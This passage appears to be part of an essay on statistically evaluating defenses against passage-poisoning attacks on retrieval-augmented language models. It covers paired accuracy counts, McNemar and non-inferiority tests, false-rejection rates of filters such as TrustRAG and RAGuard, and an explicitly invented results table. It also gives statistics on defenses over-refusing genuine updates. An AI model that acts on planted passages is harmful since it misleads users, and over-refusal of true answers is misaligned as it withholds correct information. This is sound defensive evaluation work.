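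Leaving refused questions out of the denominator also inflates accuracy. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, a system with one combination of defenses was right on 84.0% of the attacked questions it answered. But it refused to answer 76.9% of all attacked questions, so it was right on only 19.4% of the total.

### Gains and losses in a paired table

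Each question gets an answer with the defense and one without it, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Right with defense | Wrong or declined with defense |
|---|---|---|
| Right without defense | Kept (a) | Lost (b) |
| Wrong or declined without defense | Gained (c) | Missed both times (d) |

With n questions, the net change in accuracy is (c − b) / n, and the answer false-rejection rate is b / (a + b). A defense that loses 2 correct answers and gains 5 has the same net change as one that loses 22 and gains 25.

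In real systems, the total can rise or stay the same even though the system now fails on some items it handled before. When Irankhah and Arif replaced BM25, an old method that matches words, with a neural retriever called BGE and kept only the top passage, the number of Natural Questions items served rose by 708 out of 3,452. Yet BGE lost 37.5% of the items BM25 had served. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between language models and their compressed versions. The two had identical accuracy in 145 of them, but got different questions right in 128 of those 145.

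McNemar's test asks whether losses and gains differ by more than chance would explain. It ignores questions on which the two systems had the same result. If the defense had no net effect, each remaining question would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. The two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, j) / 2^(b + c), summing j from the larger of b and c up to b + c,

with a maximum of 1. In one comparison in the construction thesis, which measured how an attack affected questions it did not target, the system lost 13 answers and gained 7. The two-sided p-value is 0.26. The thesis had predicted a loss in advance and so used the one-sided value, 0.132, and it rightly calls the result inconclusive.

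The test doesn't measure how many answers a defense loses. If a defense loses 22 answers and gains 22, p is 1, even though the defense may have discarded every update in the set. Reports should therefore always give the four counts alongside the p-value.

Some losses are noise, because a model can answer the same question differently on two runs. In the construction thesis, results on 8 of 72 questions changed after a restart. Running undefended RAG twice and counting the answers that are correct on the first run but not on the second gives a baseline for the defense's losses.

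### What a hundred questions can show

TrustRAG's 82% on Natural Questions with Llama probably comes from 100 questions. The usual approximation gives a standard error of √(0.82 × 0.18 / 100), or 3.8 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, about 7.5 points, in each direction, from roughly 74% to 90%.

That approximation is unreliable for rare events. If a defense rejects none of 100 true updates, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies certainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against intervals based on it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, including paired tests. The exact upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), so a defense with a perfect score on 100 questions could still have a loss of about 3%. For rates above zero, the Wilson interval, which Irankhah and Arif use, works well with small counts and is easy to compute.

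The sample is often smaller than it looks. The answer rate is calculated only from questions that undefended RAG got right, and splitting these by memory leaves fewer in each group. Asking one question with three different mixes of passages does not make it three independent questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for related questions, which treat each group as a unit.

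Using the same questions for both systems helps. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) compares it to two students sitting the same exam rather than exams from different years. Suppose undefended RAG gets 80 of 100 questions right, and the defense loses 8 and gains 3, for a score of 75. The standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(11 − 0.25) / 100 = 3.3 points.

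If the two scores came from separate sets of 100 questions, it would be 5.9 points.

### Claiming that a defense costs nothing

In that example, the approximate 95% interval for the change in clean accuracy runs from −11.4 to +1.4 points, so the test was too small to rule out a loss of 11 points. A paper might still report "no significant difference in clean accuracy", because McNemar's test gives p = 0.23. A smaller test would have been even less likely to find a significant difference, so weaker studies can make this claim more easily.

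To support a claim that a defense causes no meaningful loss of accuracy, a team needs a non-inferiority test. Before seeing the data, the team sets a margin, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes as the largest difference that does not matter in practice. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises tying the margin to something real, such as a service agreement, rather than picking a round number. The claim holds if the whole interval for the change lies above the negative of the margin. With a margin of 5 points, the defense in the example fails because its interval extends down to −11.4, below the limit of −5.

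The construction thesis is one of the few RAG security studies to do this. It set a margin of 5 points in advance for its source filter. Measured accuracy did not change, and the lower limit on the change was −4.64 points, so the filter passed by 0.36 points. It would have failed with a margin of 4 points. If there is no agreed margin, a team can follow *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) and report the smallest margin the data support, which is 4.64 points for the thesis.

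A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four models did significantly better in one language than the other by McNemar's test, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, within the study's margin of 10.

Singh gives a formula for the number of questions needed:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × q / m²,

where q is the share of questions on which exactly one of the two systems is right, and m is the margin. It assumes no true difference and gives an 80% chance of passing. (Singh uses it for equivalence, which also has to rule out a gain. That needs about 39% more questions for the same chance.)

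| Share of questions with different results | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 248 | 1,546 |
| 20% | 495 | 3,092 |
| 30% | 742 | 4,637 |

The usual 100 questions are too few for any cell in the table. In the 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, TrustRAG lost 9% to 42% of correct answers, depending on the dataset, so the lower rows are realistic.

Even a well-run test of average accuracy can miss lost updates, because an average can hide losses on one kind of question. A margin on the answer false-rejection rate for update questions would be more useful, and testing it can take fewer questions. To show with 95% confidence that a defense loses less than 5% of correct updates, a team needs 59 update questions that undefended RAG answers correctly, and the defense must lose none of them. If it loses one, the team needs 93 in total.

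### Both error rates at the setting in use

Kumar and Sahaym found in their survey that most evaluations omit the false-positive rate. They end with six reporting rules, two of which directly concern false rejection.

One way to report false rejections is to give the share of clean passages removed and the share of planted passages missed, both at the threshold the team would deploy. Many detection papers instead give AUROC, the probability that a planted passage gets a higher suspicion score than a clean one. AUROC covers all possible thresholds, so it can be high even when the filter is useless at the chosen one. Kumar and Sahaym padded planted medical passages to a normal length with shuffled words. Their own filter kept an AUROC of 0.953 but missed 98.6% of these passages at its deployed threshold.

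The other rule is to compare defenses at the same false-positive rate, because a filter can always catch more poisoned documents by removing more documents overall. These are their results for three filters against the PoisonedRAG attack.

| Filter and collection | Clean removed as deployed | Planted missed as deployed | Planted missed when 5% of clean removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard, financial reports | 10.4% | 14.6% | 30.9% |
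| RAGuard, legal contracts | 10.8% | 7.8% | 8.7% |
| Perplexity filter, legal contracts | 0% | 55.1% | 39.2% |
| DRS, general knowledge | 15.4% | 85.4% | 97.0% |

On legal contracts, RAGuard's lead over the perplexity filter shrinks from 47 points to about 30 when both remove the same share of clean text. On financial reports, RAGuard's miss rate doubles.

TrustRAG's first stage gives each passage a yes or no rather than a score, so it can't be set to remove exactly 5% of clean text. A fair alternative is to adjust the other filter until it removes as much clean text as TrustRAG does on that collection. The same approach works for comparing whole systems, using their attack success rates at equal answer false-rejection rates.

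### Choosing the threshold by cost

Where a filter does estimate the probability p that a passage is planted, Kumar and Sahaym set its threshold with an old rule from decision theory. Letting the passage through has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false block. Let r be the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false block. Blocking is the cheaper choice when p × r ≥ 1 − p, which means

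p ≥ 1 / (1 + r).

| r | Block when the probability is at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 16.7% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 20 | 4.8% |

An operator who considers a miss 20 times worse than a false block should therefore block even passages that are about 95% likely to be genuine. The rule's main advantage is that stating r makes this choice visible.

The rule works only if p is accurate for the system where it is used. Suppose a filter was trained on data that was half planted, and it gives a passage a 95% probability of being planted, or odds of 19 to 1. In a system where one passage in 1,000 is planted, the odds fall to 19 × 1/999, and the probability is 1.9%. With r = 20, the operator should keep the passage, but the unadjusted score would block it. Kumar and Sahaym say this assumption fails for their own filter, which they calibrated on data with 34% planted passages and ran on sets with 9%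 to 75%.

The rule also gives every false block the same weight, whether the passage is one of many copies or the only report that names Lanner. An operator who expects updates should set r lower than would suit the average passage, or use a separate threshold for passages that report a change.

### When almost every passage is genuine

In Kumar and Sahaym's run of TrustRAG's released code, stage 1 removed 99.6% of planted passages and 12.2% of clean ones. At those rates, if a system retrieved 100,000 passages, 100 of them planted, stage 1 would remove about 100 planted passages and about 12,200 clean ones.

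| | Planted | Genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 100 | 99,900 |
| Removed | 99.6 | 12,188 |
| Kept | 0.4 | 87,712 |

The filter catches almost every planted passage, but it removes about 122 true passages for each planted one, so more than 99% of what it removes is genuine. Using it is better than having no filter only if missing a planted passage does at least 122 times as much harm as losing a true one. That may well be the case for medical doses, but it is unlikely for restaurant opening hours.

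The calculation is illustrative, because half the passages in that test were planted and TrustRAG's decisions depend on which passages are retrieved together. The false-rejection rate is probably not a large overestimate, since Zhou and colleagues measured 15.0% on a collection with no planted passages. The detection rate is more doubtful, because stage 1 performs poorly when only one passage is planted.

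Jin and colleagues tested CleanBase at a realistic scale, on 2.68 million Natural Questions passages plus 500 planted ones. Against the basic PoisonedRAG attack, it caught 452 of the planted passages and missed 9.6%. Its false-positive rate was 1.8%, which means it wrongly flagged about 48,000 genuine passages, or about 107 for each planted passage it caught.

### A filled-in results table

These invented results are for one model and one defense at its deployed setting. The test has 300 questions with five legitimate passages each, and every result is the majority of three runs. The last row comes from a separate run with planted passages.

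| Measure | Memory right | Memory outdated | Memory absent | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Right without defense | 78 | 75 | 72 | 225 |
| Right with defense | 95 | 58 | 70 | 223 |
| Kept | 76 | 57 | 66 | 199 |
| Gained | 19 | 1 | 4 | 24 |
| Lost | 2 | 18 | 6 | 26 |
| Lost: gave the old answer | 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Lost: declined | 1 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Lost: other wrong answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
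| Lost when undefended RAG ran again | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Answer false-rejection rate (95% interval) | 2.6% (1–9%) | 24.0% (16–35%) | 8.3% (4–17%) | 11.6% (8–16%) |
| Passage false-rejection rate | 10% | 18% | 12% | 13.3% |
| Attack success rate, without and with defense | 60%, 2% | 85%, 3% | 82%, 7% | 76%, 4% |

A paper that reports only average accuracy could conclude that a defense does no harm, even if it loses many correct answers on questions where the model's memory is outdated. Here, average accuracy falls from 75.0% to 74.3%, and McNemar's test on 26 losses and 24 gains gives p = 0.89. But where memory is outdated, the defense loses 18 of 75 correct answers and gains one (p < 0.001), and in 13 of the 18 the model goes back to the old answer. Where memory is right, the defense loses two answers, which is no more than undefended RAG loses when it is run again.

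The defense also cuts the attack success rate from 76% to 4%, and an operator whose facts rarely change might reasonably choose it.

### What to ask of a small team

Most of a table like this takes little extra work, though the small research groups that write many of these papers can fairly object that it is a lot to report. A team that reports clean accuracy with and without its defense already has the answers for the paired table and only needs to count them differently. Singh prints one evaluation twice, first as papers usually report such results and then with a margin, both directions of change and the required sample size. The fuller version needed no new experiment. Measuring passage rates also takes little computation. Kumar and Sahaym, one of whom gives a high school as an affiliation, ran their main comparison of ten defenses in 35.8 hours of processor time without a graphics card.

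Update questions take the most work, because collecting them is slow and each new model makes some of them useless. Requiring every paper to collect its own would probably lead to fewer papers, or to rushed question sets with errors in their answer keys. It makes more sense for a few groups to maintain shared sets.

A team should at least report the four paired counts on clean documents, with refusals counted separately, and publish a file showing whether the model answered each question correctly with no passages, with undefended RAG and with the defense. If the defense deletes passages, the team should also report its passage false-rejection rate at the deployed setting. The file matters most because other people can use it later to compute the intervals and separate out the questions the model can answer from memory. If licenses prevent the team from publishing the text, question IDs and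 results are enough.

A team that claims its defense is safe for changing information should also test it on about 60 update questions that undefended RAG gets right. Other teams can leave these questions out if they state in the paper that nobody has measured how many updates their defense rejects.
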